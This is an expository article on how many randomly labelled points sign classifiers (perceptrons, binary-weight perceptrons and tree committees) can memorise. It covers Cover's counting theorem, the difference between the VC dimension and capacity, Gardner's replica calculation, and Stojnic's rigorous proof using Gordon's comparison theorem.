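# How many random labels a sign classifier can memorise, and when training must fail

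## What does it mean for a sign classifier to memorise a random data set?

A sign classifier sorts inputs into two classes, plus one and minus one, by the sign of a weighted sum of the input's coordinates, or by a majority vote among several such sums. Its storage capacity is the number of random points with random labels that it can classify without error, relative to the number of coordinates. The subject began with the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's mid-century model of a single neuron. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted the labellings that one such neuron can produce and found that n weights can store about 2n random points. In the late 1980s the physicist Elizabeth Gardner reframed the question in terms of the volume of the set of weights that classify every point correctly, which made it possible to use the methods of statistical physics. *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models* (Gong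 and Li, 2026) traces the subject from there into probability theory and theoretical computer science, where researchers study the same problem as a random constraint satisfaction problem, asking whether anything satisfies all of a large number of random conditions.

### One neuron and its conditions

The basic unit is the sign neuron, usually called a perceptron. It takes an input vector x of n real numbers, multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the products and outputs the sign of the total, sgn(w·x). The weight vector w is perpendicular to a hyperplane through the origin. Inputs on the side w points towards get the output +1, and those on the other side get −1. Textbook versions often add a constant b, the bias, which moves the hyperplane off the origin. Benatti, Gramegna and Mancini (2021), in *Pattern capacity of a single quantum perceptron*, point out that a bias is equivalent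 to one more weight on an extra coordinate that always equals one, so a theory without it loses little.

A data set consists of m inputs x₁, …, xₘ with labels y₁, …, yₘ, each plus or minus one. The neuron memorises the data set if there is a weight vector w such that

yₖ (w·xₖ) > 0 for every k = 1, …, m.

The definition requires only that suitable weights exist, whether or not training can find them. Any one condition is trivial to meet (w = yₖxₖ does it), but a single w has to meet all m at once, which is harder. In Gong and Li's picture, each data point confines w to a half-space, and the solution set, the set of weight vectors that memorise the data, is the intersection of the m half-spaces. Adding a data point can shrink this intersection but never enlarge it.

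Sometimes the intersection is empty from the start. One example is the four corners of a square, (−1,−1), (−1,1), (1,−1) and (1,1), with the labels −1, +1, +1 and −1 in that order. Up to notation, this is the logical function XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. No sign neuron fits it. Without a bias, the neuron would need w·x to be negative at both (1,1) and (−1,−1), which is impossible because they are opposite vectors. Adding a bias b does not help, because the neuron's sums at those two corners then add up to 2b, as do its sums at the other two, so 2b would have to be both negative and positive. Of the sixteen possible labellings of the square, a neuron with a bias can produce fourteen, all except XOR and its reverse. Without a bias it can produce only four, because opposite corners always get opposite outputs.

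### Why the points and labels are random

As the square shows, whether a sign classifier can memorise a data set depends on both the points and the labels. A guarantee for every data set would be limited by unlucky arrangements like the square, however rare they are. Benatti and colleagues give this as their reason for taking a statistical approach. They draw the points at random, choose each label by a fair coin toss, and ask how likely it is that suitable weights exist.

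When the labels are coin tosses, there is no rule to learn, so a classifier that fits them must have memorised them. This would not follow if the labels came from a rule, such as a second sign neuron, the "teacher", with hidden weights w*. Then w* would meet all m conditions, however large m is, and a learner that fits the labels may have stored nothing beyond the n numbers of the rule. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) bases its measure of memorisation on the lack of a rule in random labels, and argues that generalisation cannot affect accuracy on labels that have no correlation with their inputs. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) combines both situations in a model where a fraction ε of the labels is random and a teacher supplies the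 rest. Setting ε = 0 gives the classical problem of learning a rule, and ε = 1 gives the capacity problem.

Randomising the labels leaves any structure in the inputs intact. *Memorization in image classification* (Attri and Guth, 2026), which trains image networks that can fit random labels, notes that regularities in the images may still influence learning. The basic theory therefore randomises the inputs too, usually by making their coordinates independent standard normal numbers or independent coin flips between plus and minus one. According to *Capacity lower bound for the Ising perceptron* (Ding and Sun, 2018), the capacities that physicists predicted for a single neuron are the same for both kinds of input.

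Inputs of this kind allow a simplification that nearly every paper in the field makes. Replace each input by x̃ₖ = yₖxₖ, which flips the points with label minus one through the origin and leaves the others alone. The conditions become

w·x̃ₖ > 0 for every k,

just as if every label had been plus one. (For XOR, the two flipped corners are (1,1) and (−1,−1) again, and no w has a positive product with both.) For a given data set this is a mere change of notation. But if the distribution of the inputs is symmetric, so that x and −x are equally likely, then x̃ₖ has exactly the distribution of xₖ, and the flipped points are still independent of one another. Nakajima (2025), in *Uniqueness of RS Saddle Point for Ising Perceptron*, uses this step to carry results about random half-spaces over to classification with random labels. A researcher may therefore set all labels to plus one and ask only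 whether m random half-spaces have a point in common.

The trick depends on the symmetry, so it fails for inputs whose coordinates are zero or one. It also fails when a constant coordinate of one stands in for a bias, because a flip changes that coordinate to minus one.

The labels therefore need not be random. Any labels chosen without looking at the inputs give the same probability of success, which is why Altschuler (2023), in *Zero-One Laws for Random Feasibility Problems*, can state the problem for random points with "arbitrary binary labels". The argument does not cover labels that depend on the inputs. For example, if a teacher assigns the labels, all the flipped points lie on one side of the teacher's hyperplane, which almost never happens with a large set of independent random points.

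### Three models

The theory changes considerably with the set of allowed weights. With spherical weights, w can be any real vector. Multiplying w by a positive number changes no output, so we can fix its length and search for it on a sphere. With binary weights, each of the n weights is plus one or minus one, so there are 2ⁿ candidates, the corners of a hypercube. Physicists call this model the Ising perceptron. The tree committee splits the n input coordinates into d equal blocks, with d odd, feeds each block to its own sign neuron, and outputs the majority vote of the d neurons.

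Stojnic (2023), in *Capacity of the treelike sign perceptrons neural networks with one hidden layer*, writes the committee's output as the sign of a sum of signs. As before, the committee memorises a data set if some choice of weights makes this output equal to the label at every point. With d = 3 hidden neurons, a point gets the right label when at least two of them output it, so each data point restricts the weights to a union of regions, one for each pair of neurons, rather than to a single half-space. Labels can still be absorbed into the inputs, because flipping the sign of an input flips every hidden output and hence the majority. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks* (2016) uses this to set all desired outputs to plus one in committees too.

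### Load, threshold and capacity

For a given n, the probability that a random data set can be memorised can only fall as m grows. When n is small, it falls gradually, so no particular value of m clearly marks the neuron's capacity. A clear boundary appears only when n is large.

We let m and n grow together while holding fixed the load, α = m/n, which is the number of data points per input coordinate. In all three models, the load is also the number of points per weight, since a tree committee has n weights in total. An event holds "with high probability" if its probability tends to one in this limit. The probability of memorising a random data set has a sharp threshold at α_c if, for every ε > 0, the data set can be memorised with high probability when the load is below α_c − ε, and with high probability cannot be memorised when the load is above α_c + ε. Physicists call such a change a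 phase transition, and α_c is called the capacity.

Papers define capacity in several ways. Ding and Sun define it as a random quantity. They add random points until no weights classify them all correctly, then divide the largest successful m by n. *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) uses the largest number of points for which at least half of all labellings are learnable. Aubin, Perkins and Zdeborová (2019), in *Storage capacity in symmetric binary perceptrons*, use the lowest load above which, with high probability, no solutions exist. They ask separately whether solutions exist with high probability at every load below it. All these definitions give the same number if the threshold is sharp. Otherwise, whether a solution exists would remain random over a range of loads, even in very large dimension.

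Sharpness therefore needs a proof, and for binary weights it was an open problem when Aubin and colleagues wrote. Xu proved it the same year, in *Sharp threshold for the Ising perceptron model* (2019), for inputs with coordinates plus and minus one. Roughly, the probability of failure climbs from ε to 1 − ε while the expected number of data points grows by a factor that tends to one as n grows. The proof bounds the excess of this factor over one by (log log n)^(−1/10), which is still about 0.84 at n = 10¹⁰⁰. The theorem therefore establishes sharpness in the limit but gives no useful estimate for any n that a computer could handle, though the true excess may well be far smaller than the bound.

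A sharp threshold is still not enough to establish a capacity in the full sense. Xu's argument shows that for each n the change happens within a narrow window, but it leaves open whether the window approaches a fixed load as n grows. In Nakajima's summary of the later sharp-threshold results, the threshold is also a sequence αₙ, with one value for each dimension. Failure is exponentially unlikely below αₙ, and success is exponentially unlikely above it. Proving that the sequence converges and finding its limit require different methods.

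### Capacity is not the VC dimension

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is an older and more widely known measure in learning theory of how much a class of classifiers can fit. It is the largest number of points, chosen as favourably as possible, for which the class can produce every possible labelling. Capacity instead measures how many typical points the class can fit when their labelling is also typical.

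The VC dimension of a sign neuron with spherical weights is n. If n points are linearly independent, the n equations w·xₖ = yₖ have a solution for any choice of labels. For any n + 1 points, there are numbers cₖ, not all zero, such that the vectors cₖxₖ sum to zero. Label each point by the sign of its cₖ, choosing either label where cₖ is zero. If some w fitted these labels, every term cₖ(w·xₖ) with cₖ ≠ 0 would be positive, but the terms sum to zero. So any n + 1 points have at least one labelling that no w can fit, and the XOR square is an example.

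One unreachable labelling hardly matters if the labels are random. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* gives an example with n = 200 and m = 250, fifty points past the VC dimension. The neuron cannot produce about 7·10⁵² of the 2²⁵⁰ labellings, but these make up only about 4·10⁻²³ of the total, so the chance of drawing one at random is negligible.

Capacity can also be smaller than the VC dimension, so neither can substitute for the other. With binary weights the VC dimension is also n. On the n unit vectors along the coordinate axes, the neuron's outputs equal its weights, so all 2ⁿ labellings occur, and 2ⁿ weight vectors are too few to produce every labelling of a larger set. The capacity is only about 0.83n points, a value that Gong and Li describe as established after more than three decades of work. It is lower than the VC dimension because a random set of n points is harder to store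 than a well-chosen one.

### Two ways for training to fail

A training run can end with some points still misclassified either because no weights fit all the data or because such weights exist but the algorithm did not find them. Above capacity, the first reason applies with high probability, and when it does, a better algorithm or a longer run cannot fit all the points. The final error count alone does not show which reason applies.

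With spherical weights, linear programming can determine whether any w fits the data set. It finds either a w that has a positive product with every x̃ₖ, or non-negative numbers cₖ, not all zero, for which the sum of the vectors cₖx̃ₖ is zero. Such numbers prove that no w fits, by the argument just given for n + 1 points. A classical theorem of linear algebra, due to Paul Gordan, guarantees that they exist whenever no w fits.

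If no numbers cₖ of this kind exist, then some real weight vector fits the data, but there may be no binary one, with every entry plus or minus one. Trying every binary vector would in principle show whether one fits, but at n = 200 there are about 1.6·10⁶⁰ of them.

Theorists therefore distinguish two thresholds for models of this kind. *Parametric RDT approach to computational gap of symmetric binary perceptron* (2026) does so for a variant of the binary-weight neuron in which each weighted sum must lie in a band around zero. The satisfiability threshold α_c is the capacity as defined above. The algorithmic threshold α_a is the load up to which an efficient algorithm can find the weights. It cannot exceed α_c, because beyond that load there are no suitable weights to find, but it may be well below.

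## Why can one neuron memorise about two random points per weight?

For a single neuron with real-valued weights, the capacity is exactly 2, and counting is enough to prove it. Take m fixed points and ask how many of their 2ᵐ possible labellings the neuron can produce. That number divided by 2ᵐ is the probability that it can memorise labels chosen by coin tosses. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, a report for the US Air Force that came a year before the better-known journal paper, gives the count for every m and n:

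C(m, n) = 2 · Σ (m−1 choose k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, n−1.

Here (a choose b) is the number of ways to pick b objects out of a, which is zero when b is larger than a. The formula assumes that the points are in general position, meaning any n or fewer of them are linearly independent. Independent Gaussian points satisfy this with probability one. Moving the points while keeping them in general position can change which labellings the neuron can produce, but not how many.

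### Adding one point at a time

The proof is easiest to follow in the space of weight vectors. Each input xₖ defines a hyperplane through the origin of that space, given by w·xₖ = 0. The neuron labels xₖ as +1 for weight vectors on one side of the hyperplane and −1 for those on the other. The m hyperplanes cut the space into regions, and two weight vectors produce the same labelling exactly when they lie in the same region, so C(m, n) is the number of regions.

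A new point xₘ₊₁ adds a hyperplane that cuts some regions in two and misses the rest. If it misses a region, every w there gives the new point the same label, so the old labelling extends in only one way. If it cuts the region, the old labelling extends in two ways. The number of labellings therefore grows by the number of regions the new hyperplane cuts.

These are exactly the regions that contain some w with w·xₘ₊₁ = 0. In the space of inputs, this means that a plane separating the old points according to their labels can pass through the new point. *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) explains that an infinitesimal shift of such a plane can put the new point on either side while keeping every old point on the same side as before. Conversely, if two weight vectors agree on all the old points but disagree on the new one, every w on the line segment between them still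 gives the old labels, and w·xₘ₊₁ passes through zero somewhere along it.

It remains to count the old labellings that a w with w·xₘ₊₁ = 0 can produce. These weight vectors fill a space of n−1 dimensions. For any of them, w·xₖ depends only on the projection of xₖ onto that space, so the problem is the original one with m points and one dimension fewer. The projected points are again in general position, because a linear dependence among n−1 of them would imply one among the same n−1 original points and xₘ₊₁. Hence

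C(m+1, n) = C(m, n) + C(m, n−1).

When n = 2, the hyperplanes are lines through the origin of a plane. Each new line cuts two of the existing sectors, so the neuron can produce 2m labellings of m points. That is 6 of the 8 possible labellings for three points, and 8 of the 16 for four.

We can solve the recursion by applying it until one point is left. Each of the m−1 steps either keeps the dimension or lowers it by one. There are (m−1 choose k) routes that lower it k times, and each ends at C(1, n−k). This term is 2 for k up to n−1 and zero after that, because a single point can receive either label as long as at least one dimension remains. Summing these terms over all routes gives Cover's formula.

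Cover traces the count of regions to the nineteenth-century Swiss mathematician Ludwig Schläfli, and lists several people who had applied it to linear classifiers by the early 1960s. In 1962 J. G. Wendel used the same recursion to find the probability that m random points on a sphere all lie in some hemisphere. This is the same as the memorisation problem, because a suitable w exists exactly when the flipped points x̃ₖ all lie in one open half-space.

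### Coin tosses and the width of the transition

Dividing C(m, n) by 2ᵐ gives the probability of success:

P(m, n) = Σ (m−1 choose k) / 2ᵐ⁻¹, summed over k = 0, 1, …, n−1.

This is the chance that m−1 tosses of a fair coin give at most n−1 heads. When m = 2n, there are 2n−1 tosses, so exactly one of heads and tails comes up at most n−1 times. By symmetry, it is heads with probability one half, so the neuron succeeds with probability exactly one half for every n.

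The number of heads has mean (m−1)/2 and standard deviation √(m−1)/2. When m is large its distribution is close to normal, so

P(m, n) ≈ Φ((2n − m)/√(m−1)),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t. The probability of success drops from about 84% at 2n − √(2n) points to about 16% at 2n + √(2n). The transition therefore gets wider in absolute terms as n grows, but its width in load is of order 1/√n and shrinks to nothing. For 100 weights, the neuron succeeds with probability 0.93 on 180 points, 0.50 on 200 and 0.09 on 220. The same three loads give very different results for smaller and larger neurons:

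| Weights n | m = 1.8n | m = 2n | m = 2.2n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.999999 | 0.50 | 0.00001 |

Cover also considers adding random points one by one until the neuron can no longer fit them all. The largest number it can fit has the same distribution as the number of fair coin tosses needed to get n heads, so its mean is exactly 2n and its standard deviation is exactly √(2n).

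The coin-toss argument proves the value one half without giving much feeling for why the balance falls at two points per weight. A second argument, for Gaussian inputs, helps. Write the m sums w·x̃ₖ, for the flipped points, as a list of m numbers. As w varies, these lists fill an n-dimensional subspace of m-dimensional space, and the neuron can memorise the data if the subspace contains a list of positive numbers. If it does not, Gordan's theorem supplies non-negative numbers cₖ, not all zero, for which the vectors cₖx̃ₖ sum to zero. That makes (c₁, …, cₘ) perpendicular to every list the neuron can produce, so it lies in the perpendicular subspace, which has m−n dimensions. Both subspaces point in uniformly random directions. The probability that a neuron with n weights fails is therefore the probability that a neuron with m−n weights succeeds on the same number of points:

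P(m, n) + P(m, m−n) = 1.

The odds are even when m−n = n. Wendel spotted this relation as a pattern in small cases before finding the general formula.

### Where n stops and 2n begins

The formula also explains why the capacity is larger than the VC dimension, n. With up to n points, the neuron can produce every labelling, because fewer than n tosses cannot give n heads. With n+1 points, it fails only if all n tosses are heads, which has probability 2⁻ⁿ and corresponds to just two of the 2ⁿ⁺¹ labellings. As more points are added, the number of labellings it cannot produce grows quickly, but their share of the total stays small well past n+1 points. With 100 weights, the share is only about 2 in 100,000 at 150 points, and it reaches half at 200 points, which is 2n.

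Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, call the VC dimension an existential threshold and Cover's capacity a universal one, because for almost every set of more than 2n points, a neuron with n weights cannot produce most of the possible labellings.

"Almost every" excludes sets that are not in general position, and for these the count is lower. Häberle and Bölcskei bound it using the rank r, which is the dimension of the space that the points span, and the Kruskal rank s, which is the largest number such that every s of the points are linearly independent. If s = r, the number of labellings is C(m, r), as if the neuron had only r weights. If 0 < s < r, the number lies strictly between C(m, s) and C(m, r). For the corners of the XOR square, r = 2 but s = 1, because opposite corners are dependent. A neuron without a bias can produce four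 labellings of these corners, which is between the bounds C(4, 1) = 2 and C(4, 2) = 8.

A bias counts as one more weight, so n+1 replaces n in the formula. General position then means that no n+1 of the points lie on a common hyperplane, whether or not it passes through the origin. The corners of the square meet this condition, since no three of them are in line, and the formula gives the right number, C(4, 3) = 14. A random labelling now has even odds of being achievable at 2n+2 points instead of 2n, which does not change the capacity in the limit. The labels must be random because a neuron with a bias can label any number of points all plus one.

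### Two bits per weight

Cover states the result as a capacity of two patterns "per variable weight". Weights are the right thing to count because the proof also holds when the neuron's inputs are any fixed functions of the data, as long as the resulting vectors are in general position. For example, a neuron that receives 1, x, y and x² + y² for each point (x, y) in the plane separates points by circles and straight lines. It has four weights, so for eight random points with random labels, the chance that some circle or line separates the two classes is exactly one half.

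Each fair-coin label is one bit of information, so a neuron that memorises about 2n labels with n weights stores about two bits per weight. It stores only the labels, so it can return the label when given an input again but cannot reproduce the input. The 2n figure assumes that the neuron only has to get the sign of each label right. The counting argument no longer works if every point must also keep a margin from the decision boundary. A neuron may fit many more points if their labels follow a rule, so success far beyond 2n is evidence of a rule.

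The number of different labellings a neuron can produce keeps growing past m = 2n, but more slowly than 2ᵐ. At m = 4n it is roughly 2 to the power 3.2n, out of 2⁴ⁿ possible labellings. That is more than three bits per weight, which exceeds the two-bit limit for memorising random labels, but a labelling drawn at random is almost never one the neuron can produce.

### Inputs made of plus and minus ones

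Random sign vectors, whose coordinates are independently plus or minus one with equal probability, need not be in general position. Two of them may coincide or be opposite, and larger sets can be linearly dependent in other ways. Füredi (1986), in *Random Polytopes in the d-Dimensional Cube*, showed that the threshold is still 2n. János Komlós had earlier placed it between 1.3n and 4.4n. Füredi's proof starts from the count for general position and subtracts a term for each linearly dependent subset of at most n points. Komlós had also proved that n random sign vectors are independent with probability tending to one, so the sum of the subtracted terms becomes negligible relative to the total. With 2n + c√(2n) random sign vectors, the probability of failure tends to Φ(c), just as for Gaussian inputs.

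Cover's formula gives only an upper bound when the data set consists of all 2ⁿ sign vectors. The labellings of this set that a neuron with a bias can produce are the Boolean threshold functions, which researchers have been trying to count since the 1960s. With n+1 weights and 2ⁿ points, the formula gives the true number, 14, for two inputs. For three inputs it gives 128, but the true number is 104, according to *Number of threshold functions of n or fewer variables* in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). Twelve planes each contain four corners of the three-dimensional cube, six along its faces and six cutting diagonally through it, and each plane reduces the count by two.

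Xie (2026), in *Boolean Threshold Functions, Neuron Capacity, and Memory Retrieval*, proved that the upper bound is nevertheless right in the limit. The number of Boolean threshold functions is 2 · (2ⁿ−1 choose n), up to a relative error of order n⁻⁹⁹. The best earlier lower bound was smaller by a factor exponential in n, and Xie reports that an earlier claim of the formula, by Irmatov, has unresolved gaps. (Xie also links to a language model's proof of a weaker version, in which the error shrinks at an unspecified rate.)

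The proof of the lower bound again uses hyperplanes in weight space, which now has n+1 dimensions. Any n independent hyperplanes meet in a line through the origin. If no other hyperplane in the collection contains that line, then different sets of n hyperplanes have different lines, and there are at least about twice as many regions as lines. Most of the proof shows that other hyperplanes rarely contain the line. Equivalently, the span of fewer than n random sign vectors in n dimensions almost never contains a sign vector other than the chosen ones and their negatives.

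For neurons with few inputs, the formula is far off despite its tiny error term. With nine inputs it gives about 1.2·10¹⁹ functions, about 85 times too many, since OEIS lists about 1.4·10¹⁷. An older conjecture that Xie cites may explain the gap. The most likely coincidence is that three sign vectors, added with suitable signs, give a fourth. Each coordinate allows this with probability 3/4, and (3/4)ⁿ shrinks slowly compared with the number of ways to choose the three vectors. If the conjecture is right, the formula should come within a few per cent of the true count only at around fifty inputs.

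For a neuron with n inputs, the base-two logarithm of Xie's count is n² − log₂(n!) + 1, with an error that vanishes as n grows. For 100 inputs this is about 9,476 bits, or 94 for each of the 101 weights. This is much larger than two bits per weight because Xie's count includes every different behaviour of the neuron on the whole cube, while the two-bit figure measures how many randomly selected corners can be given arbitrary labels, which is only about 202 for this neuron.

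To fit random labels on the entire cube, a classifier needs far more weights, and the ratio is again about two points per weight. It can use the sign of a polynomial in the n coordinates, with one weight for each coefficient. For n = 10, the cube has 1,024 corners. A polynomial of degree 4 has 386 coefficients, and Cover's bound puts its chance of fitting random labels below 10⁻¹⁴. A polynomial of degree 5 has 638, which would be more than enough if the corners were in general position, but they are not. *Almost every Boolean function has central threshold degree* (Anthony, 2026) settled a 1991 conjecture by proving that this does not matter for large n. Almost every labelling of the cube needs degree n/2, rounded up or down if n is odd, and a polynomial of that degree has about half as many coefficients as the cube has corners.

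## How is a capacity derived when exact counting is impossible?

Cover's count applies when every point only has to fall on the correct side of the boundary. Often that is not enough, because a slightly distorted copy of a stored input should still get the stored label. *On the capacity of neural networks* (2022) gives this as the reason for demanding a margin κ. For weights of unit length, the conditions become

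w·x̃ₖ ≥ κ for every k = 1, …, m,

where x̃ₖ is, as before, the kth input multiplied by its label. If the coordinates of the inputs have variance one, the sum w·x̃ₖ also has variance one for any w chosen without looking at the data, so κ = 1 requires every point to lie one standard deviation inside the correct side. Suppose that independent normal noise with standard deviation 0.5 then disturbs every coordinate of a stored input. The noise shifts the sum by a normal amount, again with standard deviation 0.5, so a point with margin 1 gets the wrong label at most 2.3% of the time. A point on the boundary would get it half the time.

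Cover's count cannot handle this demand because it is the same for all points in general position, while the margin depends on exactly where the points lie. Suppose two flipped points in the plane have equal length and are 179 degrees apart. The weight vectors that have a positive product with both fill a wedge one degree wide, and the best margin among them is less than 1% of the points' length. At an angle of 90 degrees the best margin is 71% of that length, yet the number of possible labellings is four in both cases. A theory of margins therefore has to measure the size of the regions of weight space as well as count them.

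### Gardner's calculation

Let V be the fraction of the unit sphere of weight vectors that meets all m conditions. In 1988 Gardner set out to find the load at which V shrinks to zero. The average of V over random data sets is easy to calculate. A fixed w meets each condition with probability Φ(−κ), and the conditions are independent, so the average is Φ(−κ)ᵐ, or 2⁻ᵐ when κ = 0. This is positive at every load, so it does not show the threshold. When n = 1, for example, the sphere consists of the two weights +1 and −1. With κ = 0, V is one half if all the flipped inputs have the same sign and zero otherwise, so the average of 2⁻ᵐ comes entirely from the rare data sets that the neuron can fit.

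Each new data point multiplies the remaining volume V by some factor, so log V is a sum of m contributions. Below capacity, (log V)/n settles near the same value for almost all large data sets, so Gardner averaged log V instead of V.

Averaging a logarithm directly is hard. The replica method starts from the identity

log V = limit of (Vʳ − 1)/r as r → 0.

When r is a positive whole number, Vʳ is the probability that r weight vectors, drawn independently from the sphere, all memorise the same data set. Physicists call these vectors replicas. We can hold the replicas fixed and average over the data first. Each data point produces r sums, one for each replica, and for Gaussian inputs these sums are jointly normal. The correlation between two of the sums is wᵃ·wᵇ, the cosine of the angle between the two replicas, which is called their overlap.

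After this step, the average of Vʳ depends only on the r(r−1)/2 overlaps between pairs of replicas and no longer on the random data. When n is large, one choice of overlaps contributes exponentially more to the average than all the others. To find it, Gardner assumed that every pair of replicas has the same overlap q. This assumption, called replica symmetry, is natural because nothing in the problem distinguishes one replica from another, but the overlaps in the dominant choice may still differ between pairs.

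With only q left, the formula also makes sense when r is not a whole number, and we can let r go to zero. The typical value of (log V)/n is then the minimum, over q between zero and one, of

½ log(1−q) + q/(2(1−q)) + α E[log Φ((√q·g − κ)/√(1−q))],

where g is a standard normal variable and E denotes its average. The first two terms measure how much room the sphere has for replicas with overlap q, and the last one measures how much of that room the data leave. (For whole r the dominant overlap maximises the corresponding expression. In the limit r → 0 the maximum turns into a minimum, one of the odder features of the method.)

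The minimising q is the overlap between two typical solutions, and it rises as the solution set shrinks with more data. At very small loads, two typical solutions point in almost unrelated directions. For κ = 0, numerical minimisation gives an overlap of 0.5 at a load of about 0.84 and 0.9 at about 1.70. At capacity the overlap reaches one, so all typical solutions point in the same direction.

To find the load where this happens, consider the expression for q close to one. The second term grows like 1/(2(1−q)). In the third, log Φ(−t) is close to −t²/2 when t is large, so this term falls like −α f(κ)/(2(1−q)), with

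f(κ) = E[max(κ+g, 0)²].

Together they behave like (1 − α f(κ))/(2(1−q)). If α f(κ) is less than one, this rises without limit as q approaches one, and the minimum lies at some smaller q. If α f(κ) is greater than one, it falls without limit, which means that the volume is zero. The capacity is therefore

α_c(κ) = 1 / E[max(κ+g, 0)²].

For κ = 0, only positive values of g contribute, so f is one half and the capacity is 2, as Cover found by counting. For κ = 1, the capacity is about 0.52, so requiring a margin of one standard deviation reduces the capacity by almost three quarters. The formula can also be solved for the largest margin possible on a typical data set at a given load. With one random point per weight, that margin is about 0.47.

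The calculation is not a proof, because it extends a formula for whole numbers of replicas down to zero replicas, exchanges the limits in r and n without justification, and assumes replica symmetry.

### The same capacity from a Gaussian matrix

A rigorous derivation can avoid the volume altogether. For a given w, call κ − w·x̃ₖ the shortfall at point k. It is positive when the point misses the margin. Stojnic (2013), in *Another look at the Gardner problem*, multiplies the shortfalls by non-negative numbers c₁, …, cₘ whose squares add up to one, and studies

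ξ = min over w of max over c of Σ cₖ(κ − w·x̃ₖ),

where w has unit length. If w misses the margin at any point, then putting all the weight on the missed points makes the sum positive. If w misses it nowhere, no term can be positive. The neuron can therefore memorise the data with margin κ exactly when ξ is zero or less, and it is enough to find the sign of ξ.

ξ is hard to analyse directly because it depends on all mn entries of the matrix X, whose rows are the flipped inputs. Yehoram Gordon's 1985 comparison theorem allows the matrix to be replaced by two vectors. It compares two families of normal variables, A(w, c) and B(w, c), with mean zero and equal variances. Suppose that variables sharing the same w are no more correlated in A than in B, and that variables with different w are at least as correlated in A as in B. Then the min-max of A is at least as likely as the min-max of B to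 exceed any given level. Roughly, differences between one w and another make the minimum over w lower, and correlation removes those differences.

For the neuron, the two families are

A(w, c) = −c·Xw + z and B(w, c) = g·c + h·w,

where g now stands for a vector of m independent standard normal variables, h for a vector of n more, and z for a single extra one that makes the variances match. The covariance of two variables in A, one at (w, c) and one at (w′, c′), exceeds the corresponding covariance in B by

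(1 − w·w′)(1 − c·c′).

This is never negative, and it is zero when w = w′, so the theorem applies. Adding the fixed term κΣcₖ to both families changes nothing.

The problem with two vectors has a solution we can write down. The best w points directly away from h and contributes minus the length of h. The best c is proportional to the positive parts of the numbers κ + gₖ. The value is

√(Σ max(κ+gₖ, 0)²) − √(Σ hᵢ²).

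Both square roots are random, but they vary little relative to their size. A quantity that depends on many independent variables, but only slightly on each, usually stays very close to its average, an effect called concentration of measure. For n = 10,000, the second root is about 100, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 that doesn't grow with n. The two roots are therefore close to √(m f(κ)) and √n, and the extra variable z is negligible beside them. If m f(κ) exceeds n by any fixed proportion, the probability that ξ is positive approaches one exponentially fast as n grows, and no weights memorise the data.

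For a w chosen without looking at the data, f(κ) is the average squared shortfall per point, where points that meet the margin have zero shortfall. The vector of all m shortfalls therefore has length about √(m f(κ)). Adjusting the n weights to the data can reduce this length by at most about √n, so some shortfall always remains when √(m f(κ)) is larger than √n.

### What convexity adds

Gordon's theorem bounds a min-max from below, so as used so far it can show that memorisation fails, but not that it succeeds. When κ is zero or more, convexity also makes it possible to prove success.

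The unit sphere is not a convex set. But for a positive margin we may let w range over the whole ball of vectors no longer than one, because a shorter vector that meets the conditions still meets them after we stretch it to unit length. Stretching only makes the positive sums larger. The vectors in the ball that meet all the conditions form a convex set, and once c also ranges over a ball (its non-negative part), the minimum over w and the maximum over c can change places without changing the value. The negative of ξ, in this relaxed form, is then itself a min-max, with the minimum over c on the outside. Stojnic applies Gordon's theorem a second time, and the comparison now shows that memorisation succeeds with high probability when m f(κ) is below n. For κ = 0 it is enough to apply the result with a slightly positive margin. The two halves meet at

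α_c(κ) = 1/f(κ),

which is Gardner's formula.

The reversed problem is to find a proof that no suitable w exists. Suppose that some non-negative numbers cₖ make the vector Σcₖx̃ₖ shorter than κΣcₖ. A unit vector w with margin κ would have an inner product of at least κΣcₖ with this vector. That is impossible, because a unit vector's inner product with any vector is at most that vector's length. The numbers cₖ correspond to Gordan's numbers for κ = 0, where the weighted sum had to be exactly zero. Convexity guarantees that such numbers exist whenever memorisation with a positive margin κ is impossible.

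Shcherbina and Tirozzi proved the formula before Stojnic, in 2003. They also confirmed Gardner's prediction for the volume of the solution set, which Gordon's theorem does not give. Michel Talagrand later reached the same results by a related route. Stojnic's proof is shorter and assumes only that the inputs are Gaussian. He argues that it extends to coin-flip inputs by Jarl Lindeberg's standard technique of replacing one kind of random variable with another.

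### Random duality theory

The same argument works for many other problems. Stojnic calls the general method random duality theory, and his paper on committees, Stojnic's capacity bound for networks of sign neurons, lists four steps:

1. Write the question as an optimisation problem whose value decides it. For the neuron this is the min-max ξ.
2. Use Gordon's theorem to replace the random matrix by independent random vectors. Stojnic calls the result the random dual.
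3. Solve the random dual, and use concentration of measure to turn its random value into a definite number.
4. Check whether the bound is exact, a property he calls strong random duality.

The last step works when the original problem has strong duality in the ordinary sense, meaning that the minimum and maximum can be swapped for any particular matrix. In *Fully lifted random duality theory*, Stojnic (2023) calls this the key observation behind the original theory. The first three steps do not need convexity, so they also give upper bounds for binary weights and for committees, where the last step is unavailable.

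The comparison method and Gardner's calculation both remove the matrix, leaving a small problem about normal variables, and both give f(κ) when κ ≥ 0. Gardner's calculation also gives the overlap between solutions, but only the comparison method gives a proof.

### Negative margins

A negative margin κ allows every point to lie on the wrong side of the boundary by up to |κ|. Stojnic (2013), in *Negative spherical perceptron*, concedes that this has little merit as a model of memory, but it is perhaps the simplest way to make the problem non-convex while keeping real-valued weights. Montanari, Zhong and Zhou (2021), in *Tractability from overparametrization*, study it for that reason, as a small model of the non-convex problems in machine learning. Silvio Franz and Giorgio Parisi had earlier used it as a toy model of packed hard spheres. In this comparison, each data point rules out a cap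 of the sphere of weight vectors, much as a fixed ball in a box rules out the positions where another ball would overlap it.

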